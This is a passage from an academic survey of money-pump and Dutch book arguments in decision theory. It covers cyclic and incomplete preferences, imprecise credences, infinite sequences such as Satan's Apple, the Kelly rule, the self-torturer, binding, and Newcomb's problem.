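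Frank Ramsey, who mentioned Dutch books in passing in 1926, seems to have had a different fault in mind. He wrote that the choices of someone with such credences would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the bookmaker as a dramatic illustration of this fault. The two tickets together amount to a dollar. The forecaster values that dollar at $1.10 as two tickets and at $1.00 as a banknote, so the bookmaker can sell it to him as tickets and buy it back as a banknote. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and thinks it is a flaw even if nobody exploits it, and even if somebody rewards it.

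The value of a package need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Someone might pay $10 for either of two umbrellas but not $20 for both. So if the forecaster values the tickets at 70 and 40 cents separately but the pair at only $1, perhaps he isn't valuing the same thing in two ways. But a second umbrella is worth less because the first already keeps its owner dry. It is harder to see why a ticket that pays $1 in the rain should be worth less to someone who also has a ticket that pays $1 in dry weather, at least when the sums are small.

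Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, gives a similar account of cyclic preferences. Suppose the candidate can choose among all three contracts at once. Whichever she picks, she prefers another, so her preferences cannot settle her choice. Levy considers this the real defect, and her vulnerability to the dean "indicative, not constitutive" of it.

On this reading the loss is only a symptom, so the argument doesn't need premise 3, that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative. The critic has to say what the fault is without mentioning the money. This is easy for the forecaster, who puts two prices on the same dollar. It is harder for the candidate, because she might find all three contracts equally acceptable when she sees them together and have circular preferences only when she compares them in pairs. She could then choose from the three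 without trouble, and Levy would need another account of what her fault is.

### Exploitable but not irrational

Rabinowicz thinks preferences and beliefs should be judged by whether they have good grounds, not only by what happens to the people who hold them. Cyclic preferences can have reasonable grounds. For example, each walk across a lawn saves a little time and leaves no visible mark, so the walker always prefers to cross once more. But the walker also prefers an untouched lawn to the mud that a thousand crossings would leave.

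Rabinowicz's main example is about belief. A woman thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone will brainwash her tonight into doubting a claim H. If that happens, tomorrow she will have a credence of 1/2 in H, but she thinks today that H would still be 3/4 likely. Today a bookmaker sells her two bets:

- for $1, a bet that pays $5 if she is brainwashed
- for $15, a bet that pays $20 if H is true, with her money back if she is not brainwashed

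Both bets are fair by her present credences. If she is brainwashed, the bookmaker buys back the bet on H tomorrow for $10, which will then seem fair to her, so she gains $4 on the brainwashing bet and loses $5 on H. If she isn't brainwashed, she loses the $1 she bet on being brainwashed. Either way, she loses $1. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that people who distrust their own future credences are always open to a Dutch book of this kind.

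She can foresee this and still be unable to avoid it. Suppose the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's deal to her brainwashed self whatever she does today. By her present credences, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the deal will take place, and it would then cost her $5 on average, so she already faces an expected loss of $1. Today's bets turn that into a certain loss of $1, and a tiny bonus is enough to make her accept them. But she is surely right not to trust a brainwashed self. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable "by itself does not prove irrationality", which amounts to rejecting premise 3. Someone who wants to keep the premise could reply that the credence she will have tomorrow is irrational.

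Rabinowicz admits that the candidate doesn't expect her mind to deteriorate, so the example may not carry over to cyclic preferences. He therefore adds a comparison with a married couple who share their property but trade separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. An exploiter lets her trade x for y, then him y for z, then her z for x, and charges a fee each time. The couple have paid to get back what they started with, though neither has irrational preferences. A person who makes separate decisions at different times may be in a similar position.

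Hedden has defended a similar view by comparing a person's successive selves to players in a game in which everyone chooses sensibly but does badly. Gustafsson points out that such players want different things, as the husband and wife do. The candidate wants the same things throughout and always knows what she has already done, so she should be able to coordinate with herself. This seems to defend premise 3 well when the preferences are cyclic and stable, but it doesn't apply to people who expect their beliefs or desires to change. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that the candidate will pay, but leave open whether this makes her irrational.

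### Options that someone can't rank

People with circular preferences are probably rarer than people who can't rank two options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, discussing whether advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A woman may prefer neither to the other without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but the extra dollar may make no difference to her. This gap in her preferences violates completeness, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so she can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

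A simple pump can lead her to lose money but can't force her to. She has the egg, and someone offers her the album for it, then offers to sell her the egg back for the album and $1. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up with the egg but $1 poorer, or she might refuse either one. Gustafsson thinks she should keep the egg, because nothing she could get by giving it up is better, and one possible result is worse. The general rule is to avoid an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better.

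Gustafsson then constructs a pump that works on people who follow this cautious rule. Again, accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep the egg | egg less $1 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2 to keep the egg | egg less $2 | she gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album | album | she gets offer 4 |
| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | album less $1 | egg |

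At offer 4 she might accept or refuse, since she can't rank the egg against the album less $1. Refusing offer 3 could leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. So at offer 3 she would take the album. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could leave her with the egg less $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts offer 1, paying $1 to keep an egg she could have kept for nothing.

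Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy that blocks every pump of this kind: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. If she follows it here, she won't take the album less $1 at offer 4, because she has turned down the album. She won't pay $2 at offer 2, because she has turned down paying $1. So if she refuses offer 1, she will end up with either the egg or the album. She considers neither worse than the egg less $1, so she has no reason to pay.

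The policy also never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows the offers, uses backward induction and has no circular preferences. Suppose it did. It would forbid some option B because she had turned down a better option, A, and leave her only C, which she likes less than B. But if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Both of the options ahead of her would then have been worse than A, so she would have foreseen this and taken A.

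She can follow this policy without preferring the album to the egg less $1. The policy requires her to keep the album only if she has already turned down the egg, and in a fresh choice between the album and the egg less $1 she might take either.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and accepts that it would block the pump if rationality required it. But it is hard to see why rationality would require it. At offer 4, the only objection to taking the album less $1 is that she could have had the album without losing the $1, but that option is gone, so it is a sunk cost.

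Thornley and Gustafsson are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks whether agents who can't rank everything are bound to lose, and the policy shows that they aren't. Gustafsson asks whether such incomplete preferences are rationally permissible. Premise 1 of the argument from predictable loss is about what a theory permits or requires, so a theory that permits incomplete preferences and allows but doesn't require Thornley's policy still permits the losing series of choices. To rule it out, the theory would have to require the policy. This matters a lot because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions of the theorem assume completeness.

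Someone who thinks that some gaps are obviously reasonable can instead deny premise 3, as *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* does. The paper considers someone who can't rank coffee against tea. She turned down a slightly better coffee earlier and now has to choose between an ordinary coffee and a tea. If it is less rational to end up with something worse than one could have had, she must take the tea. But if she had turned down a slightly better tea, she would have to take the coffee. The drinks in front of her are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how rationality could favour the tea in one and the coffee in the other. The paper concludes that people can money pump themselves without being any less rational for it. Gustafsson agrees that only the drinks still on offer should matter, but still considers the losing series of choices irrational and blames the gap.

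### Elga's two bets

Beliefs can produce gaps too. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that no exact number is the right credence for an onlooker to have that the next object will be toothpaste, and that her credence should cover a range, say from 10 to 80 per cent. Elga disagrees. He imagines offering her two bets, one right after the other, and telling her about both in advance.

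| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Someone with an exact credence will accept bet A if her credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so she will always accept at least one. For the onlooker, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Both bets therefore seem optional for the onlooker, but if they are, she may refuse both and forgo a sure $5.

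This is a sure loss, but nobody has taken any money from her. Gustafsson thinks that giving an exploiter something for nothing is more worrying than ending up with less than one could have had, since an infinite series of offers can leave people with impeccable preferences with less than they could have had. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

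Elga argues against several ways of making the onlooker accept one of the bets. One is for her to bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. Elga objects that she should then pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste, when the point of having a range was that the evidence doesn't support such precision. Another is for her credence to narrow to between 60 and 80 per cent when she refuses bet A. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, a person unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat.

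She could also plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A, or call the pair of refusals irrational without calling either one irrational. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has just refused bet A. Bet B has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her bet A, so it is mysterious how her earlier refusal could make it irrational to refuse bet B.

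Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds Elga's argument inadequate. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Grilo (2026), who agrees with Elga, posted a summary of the paper on an online forum. Some of the discussion there was about whether foresight is enough to protect the onlooker.

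It does save her from Elga's bets, if she follows Gustafsson's cautious rule. Refusing bet A could leave her with nothing, which is worse than having both bets. Accepting it leaves her with bet A alone or with both, and neither is worse, across her whole range of credences, than anything she could get by refusing. So she should accept bet A. Sally's case is no objection, because the onlooker takes account of a bet she can still make, not one she has already refused.

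But caution also makes her vulnerable to the pump with the egg and the album. Suppose she already holds bet B and can't rank it against having no bet at all. Someone can get her to pay $1 to keep what she has by replacing the egg with bet B and the album with no bet. Thornley's policy would protect her, but it requires her to consider options she has already turned down, and Elga thinks Sally has no reason to do that.

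## Sequences of sound choices that end in ruin

A series of choices can ruin someone whose beliefs and preferences seem faultless. When someone loses money to a money pump or a Dutch book, by contrast, a critic can usually blame a fault in the preferences or credences she started with.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version (2010), from *Binding and Its Consequences*, the first piece is half of the apple, the second is a quarter, the third is an eighth and so on. Each piece's value to Eve equals its size, and leaving the Garden has a value of −10. Satan offers her the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds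 later, the third 15 seconds after that and so on, so he has offered them all after two minutes.

Eve believes that taking the first piece will not affect which of the others she takes. Let s be the total size of the other pieces she takes.

| | She takes finitely many other pieces | She takes infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first piece | s + 1/2 | s + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse the first piece | s | s − 10 |

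If Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces, she keeps the Garden whether or not she takes this one. If she takes infinitely many, she loses it whether or not she takes this one. In both cases taking the piece leaves her better off by 1/2, so taking it dominates refusing it. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which is worth 1/4, and to every piece after it. Eve therefore takes them all, eats a whole apple worth 1, incurs the penalty of 10 and ends up at −9. She would have had 0 by refusing everything and 1,023/1,024 by stopping after ten pieces, and she knew this before Satan made his first offer.

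If there were only ten pieces, and Eve would lose the Garden for taking all ten, she would take nine and refuse the last. When there are infinitely many, no single piece determines whether she loses the Garden. At every moment before the two minutes are up, she has taken only finitely many. She can't use backward induction, because there is no last offer to start from. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers her the next one, she will still do better by taking it, whatever she does afterwards.

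The reasoning would fail if Eve's present choice influenced her later ones. If taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But the influence would have to be almost perfectly reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if, after refusing, she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

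The argument for taking every piece would also fail if Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing an outfit. If one pair of trousers goes better than any other with everything in a finite wardrobe, the best outfit must include it. But Eve has no best set of pieces, since she can improve any finite set by adding one more. Each piece would improve whatever set she has, but it doesn't follow that she should take all of them, which is worse than taking nothing.

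This casts doubt on premise 3 of the argument from predictable loss, that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative. Everything Eve could do is foreseeably worse than something else she could do, so the premise would make every pattern irrational, including stopping after a million pieces. A critic could weaken the premise to the claim that no rational pattern leads to a voluntary loss. Eve could then rationally stop after a million pieces, but taking them all would still be irrational, because she could have walked away with 0. *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends causal decision theory against two arguments of this kind and examines what they would need to succeed.

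### McGee's coin bets

The philosopher Vann McGee devised a similar trap in 1999, using bets. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, he offers a gambler an endless list of bets. The first five appear below, where a blank means that she neither wins nor loses.

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
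| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 | |
| All the bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Every bet is favourable. The first is worth $1.50 on average, which is half of $3. The second is worth a quarter of $9 minus half of $4, or 25 cents. The third is worth 12.5 cents, and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. But if she takes them all, she is certain to lose $1, so the man with the coin can collect it before tossing. If tails first comes up on the third toss, for example, she wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4.

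The average values of the separate bets add up to a gain of $2, yet the whole set is worth −$1. If she takes only the first ten bets, she loses $1 unless the first nine tosses all land heads, which has a chance of 1 in 512. If they do, she has an even chance of winning $3,069, which she gets if the tenth toss lands tails. She will almost certainly lose $1, but her average result is a gain of just under $2. With more bets, the prize that makes up for the likely loss becomes bigger and less likely, and if she takes them all, there is no such prize.

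The usual remedy is to require that a rational person's utilities have an upper limit. Each new bet replaces the last prize with one that is half as likely, so it is worth taking only if she values the new prize about twice as much. With a limit, the prizes can't keep doubling in value, and she will eventually turn a bet down. *Trust in Bayes*, an online essay about McGee's argument, notes that the trap doesn't require her utility to rise in proportion to anything or ever be infinite, as long as it can always go higher.

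Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to impose a limit on utilities. In their example, for any chance, however small, there is some number of extra years large enough that Methuselah would prefer that chance of getting them to a certain dollar. His preferences seem coherent, but they imply unlimited utilities. A similar puzzle arises for people with limited utilities. The man with the coin could split his bets among infinitely many people, so that each risks only $1 for a possible gain of more than $2. Everyone would have a favourable bet, and he would still be certain to profit. Everyone in an infinite group can also gain without any chance being involved. If friend 1 hands $1 to friend 0, friend 2 hands $2 to friend 1, and so on without end, everyone gains a dollar.

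They conclude that infinite Dutch books are not a sign of irrationality. In their view, the best reason to worry about a Dutch book is that someone who approves of every bet in a set is committed to approving of the whole set. This principle is plausible for the forecaster who paid $1.10 for two tickets that together were worth a dollar. But it fails for infinite sets, because Eve has no good reason to approve of taking all the pieces, even though she has good reason to approve of taking each one.

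A finite number of choices can also lead to a foreseeable loss. In another of their cases, a lottery has secretly fixed the values of two tickets, A and B, each of which is worth infinitely much on average. Whichever ticket's value a player learns, the other ticket is then worth more on average. If she learns that A is worth $4, for example, there is a 3 in 7 chance that B is worth $8 and a 4 in 7 chance that it is worth $2, which averages about $4.57. She therefore pays a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The organisers then erase her memory of A's value and tell her that B is worth $8. Now A is worth about $9.14 on average, so she pays another cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. The two exchanges cancel out, and she has lost two cents. She could have foreseen this before the first exchange, whatever the tickets were worth. She doesn't misuse the information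 she has at either point, although one could blame the loss on her forgetting.

### Double or nothing

Suppose a gambler has $1 and can bet at even odds on something that has a 60 per cent chance of happening. She stakes everything she has, 20 times in a row. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 (0.6 × 2), so after 20 bets it is about $38. But she ends up with nothing unless she wins every bet, and the chance of that is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If she does win them all, she has $1,048,576.

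Repeating a favourable bet usually helps a gambler. If she has plenty of money and stakes $1 each time, she has about a 97 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. But if she stakes everything each time, one loss wipes out all her earlier winnings.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. If she stakes a share f, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. In the long run she wins about 60 per cent of the rounds, so her money grows by a factor of about (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per round. This is greatest when f is 0.2, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Staking that difference is the Kelly rule for bets at even odds.

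| Share staked each round | Average multiple after 20 rounds | Median multiple after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 38 | 0 |

In a long enough game, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share. This does not refute the rule of maximising expected utility, which tells a person whose utility is linear in money to stake everything. For such a person, a million dollars is a million times as good as one dollar, so a tiny chance of it can be worth more than a likely modest gain. She would choose the all-or-nothing plan at the start and each of its steps along the way, and by her own standards no other plan does better on average. Premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss is therefore false of her, unless "worse off" means worse off in most cases, which she has no reason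 to care about for its own sake. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar criticism of the Kelly rule in 1971.

Hardly anyone values money linearly. If doubling her money is worth the same to a person however rich she is, she maximises expected utility by following the Kelly rule, and she never stakes everything. The near-certain ruin shows how strange linear utility is, but it doesn't show that someone with that utility is choosing badly.

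A limit on utility isn't enough to prevent this result. Suppose her utility is linear up to $1 million and flat beyond it. She will still stake everything 20 times if she keeps winning, because even at $524,288, a 60 per cent chance of a million is worth more to her than what she has. She then stops, so her ruin is nearly certain. If her utility has no limit and the game has no end, one more round always looks better than stopping, and if she never stops, she goes broke with probability 1.

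Her expected wealth then rises without limit, from 1.2 to 1.44 and so on, but never stopping is worth 0. Likewise, stopping after one piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, after two 3/4 and after three 7/8, but never stopping is worth −9. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014).

### The self-torturer

A finite series of steps can also end badly without gambling. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth the money. If he takes every step, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly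 give back the money to return to 0. He can foresee this, because he may try all the settings each week before he decides.

White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) treats this as an especially clear example of a common predicament, in which one act does little harm but many do a lot. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* compares it with quitting smoking. The smoker would always rather quit after one more cigarette, but she would rather quit now than never.

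Unlike Eve's preferences, the self-torturer's run in a circle. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Many theorists conclude that he should change his preferences. Quinn thinks this avoids the question of what the self-torturer should do given the preferences he has, and the self-torturer may be unable to change them anyway.

Foresight can save him from the pain, but it may also leave him with no money. Suppose that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are less than 100 apart and the lower one otherwise. By backward induction, he would go on to 1,000 from any setting between 901 and 999, but he would stop at 900. So he would go on to 900 from any setting between 801 and 899, but he would stop at 800. This pattern repeats down to 0, where he refuses the first step because it would lead him to 100. He earns nothing, although he would have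 preferred any setting from 1 to 99 to staying at 0.

Quinn thinks the self-torturer should pick a reasonable stopping point and stay there. But if he picks 50, he will still prefer 51 when he gets to 50, and it isn't obvious why he should forgo another $10,000. Portmore replies that the self-torturer can get to 51 in only two ways. He might nudge the dial by accident, but he can't choose to do that. Or he might reconsider his resolution to stop, but he made it to resist the temptation of more money. Following the philosopher Richard Holton, Portmore holds that it is contrary to reason to give up a resolution because of the temptation it was meant to defeat, as long as the person was right to make it and nothing else relevant has changed.

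Portmore accepts that the man would be better off at 51, and even that he should take a pill that would make him nudge the dial by accident. This is an odd combination, because if the man takes the pill to get another $10,000, he seems to have given in to the same temptation.

### Whether to blame the inability to bind oneself

A resolution to stop after a million pieces might help Eve in the same way, but Arntzenius and colleagues think a plan she can revise gives her no reason to refuse the next piece. They accept that if she can't influence her later choices, rationality requires her to take every piece. If she could bind herself at the start to stop at a million, she would do so and stay in the Garden. In their view, people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". This amounts to denying premise 3.

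To make this easier to accept, they give Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers, who sit in separate cubicles, decide about one piece each, and want only what is best for her. Adviser 37 knows that his decision won't affect anyone else's, so he should take piece 37, and the others should reason the same way. An adviser who follows evidential decision theory might refuse his piece because refusing would be good evidence that similar advisers refuse theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues follow causal decision theory and reject this reasoning.

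Gustafsson argues that the job candidate can coordinate with herself because her aims stay the same and she knows her own past choices. The example also weakens this argument. The advisers all want the same thing and still ruin Eve. Unlike them, Eve knows what she has already done, but this doesn't help her, because all she ever learns is that she has taken finitely many pieces so far, which is no reason to refuse the next one.

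Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, on which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An agent can bind herself, in this sense, if she has an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. Willpower isn't enough, because someone who always follows causal decision theory would use it to do what the theory recommends, which is to take the next piece.

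Meacham rejects the principle. A theory that leads people to disaster in one situation can't be defended by pointing out that they would do well in another situation where they had more options. Being able to bind oneself is useful, but so is knowing everything, and nobody thinks a theory of choice can ignore people who don't know everything.

A weaker principle is more plausible. If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, then the result is no objection to any particular theory. But this doesn't help causal decision theory, because some theories do avoid Eve's disaster. Meacham constructs one, called cohesive decision theory, which assesses complete policies by the credences and utilities that the agent started with:

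Value of policy P = Σ Pr₀(w : P) × u₀(w)

Here w is a way things might turn out, u₀(w) is its initial utility, and Pr₀(w : P) is the agent's initial credence in w supposing that she follows P. The theory has causal and evidential versions, which calculate that credence differently. In both, she does whatever the best policy prescribes for her situation, so she does what she would have bound herself to do, without needing to bind herself.

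No policy is best for Eve, so Meacham allows her any policy whose value is extremely close to 1, the value that the good policies approach. If the permitted gap is a millionth, she may take the first 20 pieces and stop. But she may also take 21 or 22, since those policies are good enough too. Premise 1 also covers what a theory merely permits, so a critic can still object if Eve may keep switching to a policy with one more piece.

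Cohesive decision theory has other drawbacks. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best policy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even though she doesn't expect to carry out the rest of the policy.

The Binding Principle would also affect the dispute over Newcomb's problem. It would excuse EDT in some cases where its followers do badly, because they would have bound themselves in advance if they could. But it wouldn't excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem itself, because the predictor might have made its forecast before the agent was born, and then she could never have changed what is in the box by binding herself.

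Bartha and colleagues also examine the appeal to binding, along with solutions in which an agent's beliefs about what she will do change as she deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. To see why, suppose that Eve foresees ending up at −9 and someone offers to send Satan away for a fee of 8. She should pay, even though she could have refused every piece for free. The job candidate likewise paid $20 to keep a contract she already had. If Eve can pay needlessly with faultless preferences, then the candidate's payment doesn't by itself show that her preferences are at fault.

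A defender of money pumps can reply that the candidate faces only three offers, and that infinite cases are special. The principle about sets of bets fails, which gives this reply some support. But in both Eve's case and the simpler pump against the candidate, the agent does what seems best at each point and can't rely on her later self to refuse what she will then prefer. The defender needs to explain why this excuses Eve and not the candidate. The most obvious answer is that the candidate's preferences are circular, but this assumes that circular preferences are irrational, which the pump was supposed to prove.

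### Whether a whole sequence can be irrational

Hedden (2012) calls cases like these "diachronic tragedy" in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. In one two-choice example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a Russian nobleman is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be a fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign whatever he will do later, and at 60 he prefers to give whether or not he signed. If he does both, the gifts cancel out and he has lost the money, which he considers worse at both ages than making neither gift.

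Hedden denies that a sequence of rational choices, such as the nobleman's gifts, can itself be irrational, because rational requirements apply only to a person's options, and her only options at any time are the decisions she can make then. Suppose a hiker could ford a swollen creek but doubts that she can, so she looks for another crossing. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it. Hedden concludes that a person's options must be things that she can do, that she believes are fully under her control, and that depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Only decisions fit this description. The nobleman can decide at 20 to make the first gift and not the second, but whether he carries this out also depends on what he decides at 60.

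We therefore have to look at each decision to find out whether he was irrational. If he believed at 20 that he could commit himself never to make the second gift, but didn't, he made a mistake at 20. If he believed that he had no control over his older self, it was rational to sign and also rational to give the money at 60, so he lost it without making an irrational decision. On this view, it is a category mistake to apply premise 3 to a series of choices rather than a single one.

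Hedden doesn't conclude that all preferences are rational. A person with circular preferences may be irrational for a different reason. There can't be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A, so the person's reasons can't support all three preferences. Eve's preferences don't have this defect, and Hedden considers them perfectly defensible.

If sequences of choices can't be irrational, it is puzzling that some look so foolish. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) compares two game shows. In both, a contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses a box to take home. In the first show, she knows which box contains a beach holiday and which contains a skiing holiday. She puts the voucher in with the beach holiday, then changes her mind and goes skiing without it. In the second show, she puts the voucher into the box that has a 5 in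 6 chance of containing the holiday she prefers. She then learns her holiday is in the other box, so she takes that one. Both contestants could have had the same holiday and an extra $50, but only the first seems irrational.

Doody's explanation is that people want to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, so she passed up a chance to get something she wanted. The second couldn't hide her bad luck. If this is right, the first contestant made her mistake in a single choice, and we don't need a rule about sequences to explain it. But the explanation doesn't apply to someone who cares only about money. Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such people, though most of the cases in this debate are about them.

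Others think that rationality does govern whole plans or sequences. Arntzenius and colleagues object that such rules couldn't motivate anyone, because people only face individual decisions at particular times. They consider Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. They think he made a mistake if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", and this would have made him more likely to win, but he didn't form it. If he couldn't form it, or formed it and was unlucky, they think he made no mistake.

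Someone who believes in rules for whole sequences will find this hard to accept, because Fred could have said "1" every time without giving up anything on any occasion. Eve, by contrast, would have had to refuse a piece of apple that she wanted and could have eaten without changing whether she stayed in the Garden.

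## Newcomb's problem: if two-boxers are rational, why are they poorer?

A critic can blame Eve's loss on the infinite number of offers she faced. In Newcomb's problem, a person makes one choice between two options, and her beliefs and aims never change. Followers of CDT still tend to leave with $1,000, while followers of EDT tend to leave with $1,000,000. One-boxers have long asked "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" to taunt two-boxers about this difference.

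Suppose the predictor is right about 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both. The taunt then becomes an argument:

1. One-boxers get $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000).
2. Two-boxers get $11,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000).
3. So one-boxers end up far richer on average than two-boxers.
4. The agent knows this before she chooses.
5. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

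CDT tells her to take both boxes, so if the conclusion is true, CDT is false. Nobody disputes the figures, which follow from the description of the problem, but people do dispute the last step. Premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss requires a better alternative to be available to her, not just that other people earn more.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good for one-boxers to do better. If it is right with probability p, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × p and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p), so one-boxers average more when p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

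Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. The statistician Radford Neal doubts this. In any case, he points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that the argument from average returns seems to work as well at 51 per cent as at 95. Someone who accepts it only for a nearly perfect predictor is probably moved by something besides the averages. She may find it easier to think of herself as an exception when the predictor misjudges one person in ten than when it misjudges one in ten thousand.

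### Riches reserved for the irrational

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, answered this question in 1978. They argued that if a good predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis agreed in *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (1981) that the riches "were reserved for the irrational". A typical two-boxer faces an empty opaque box, so the $1,000 she gets is the most she could have got. A typical one-boxer faces a full opaque box and would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

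On this account, premise 2 is false of the two-boxer because the million was never available to her. A critic may reply that she would have been better off as a one-boxer, since the predictor would then have put the million in the box. Lewis can accept this and reject premise 3 instead, because it would only mean that the predictor has arranged for rational people to get less money.

*Two-boxing is irrational* disputes the claim about what she would have got. A man who trusts the predictor and hasn't yet decided has good reason to say "If I were to take both, I would get only a thousand", and no reason to say that he would get $1,001,000. He can therefore say that he would get more by taking one box. Lewis would call this a backtracking conditional. Another example is "If Tom were at his desk by now, he would have caught the early train", where the speaker imagines a different present and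 adjusts the past to fit. Lewis relies on conditionals that hold the past fixed. People use both kinds, so we can't tell from ordinary speech which should guide a choice.

Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must accept that a predictor can make rational people foreseeably poor. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that were possible, evidential theorists would have the same complaint as two-boxers.

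Lewis proved that a predictor can't reliably reward choices that evidential decision theory (EDT) counts as irrational. Suppose the predictor leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally. EDT favours one-boxing if the agent's credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. If one-boxing is irrational, it is excellent evidence of the million, so EDT recommends it, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out two-boxing being irrational. If the choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the choices don't tie.

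Once an agent knows which choice the predictor rewards, evidential decision theory tells her to make that choice. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a rational person could end up poor when the policy for giving rewards is known. Lewis concluded, with regret, that one-boxers and two-boxers were at a standoff.

### When the million is in plain view

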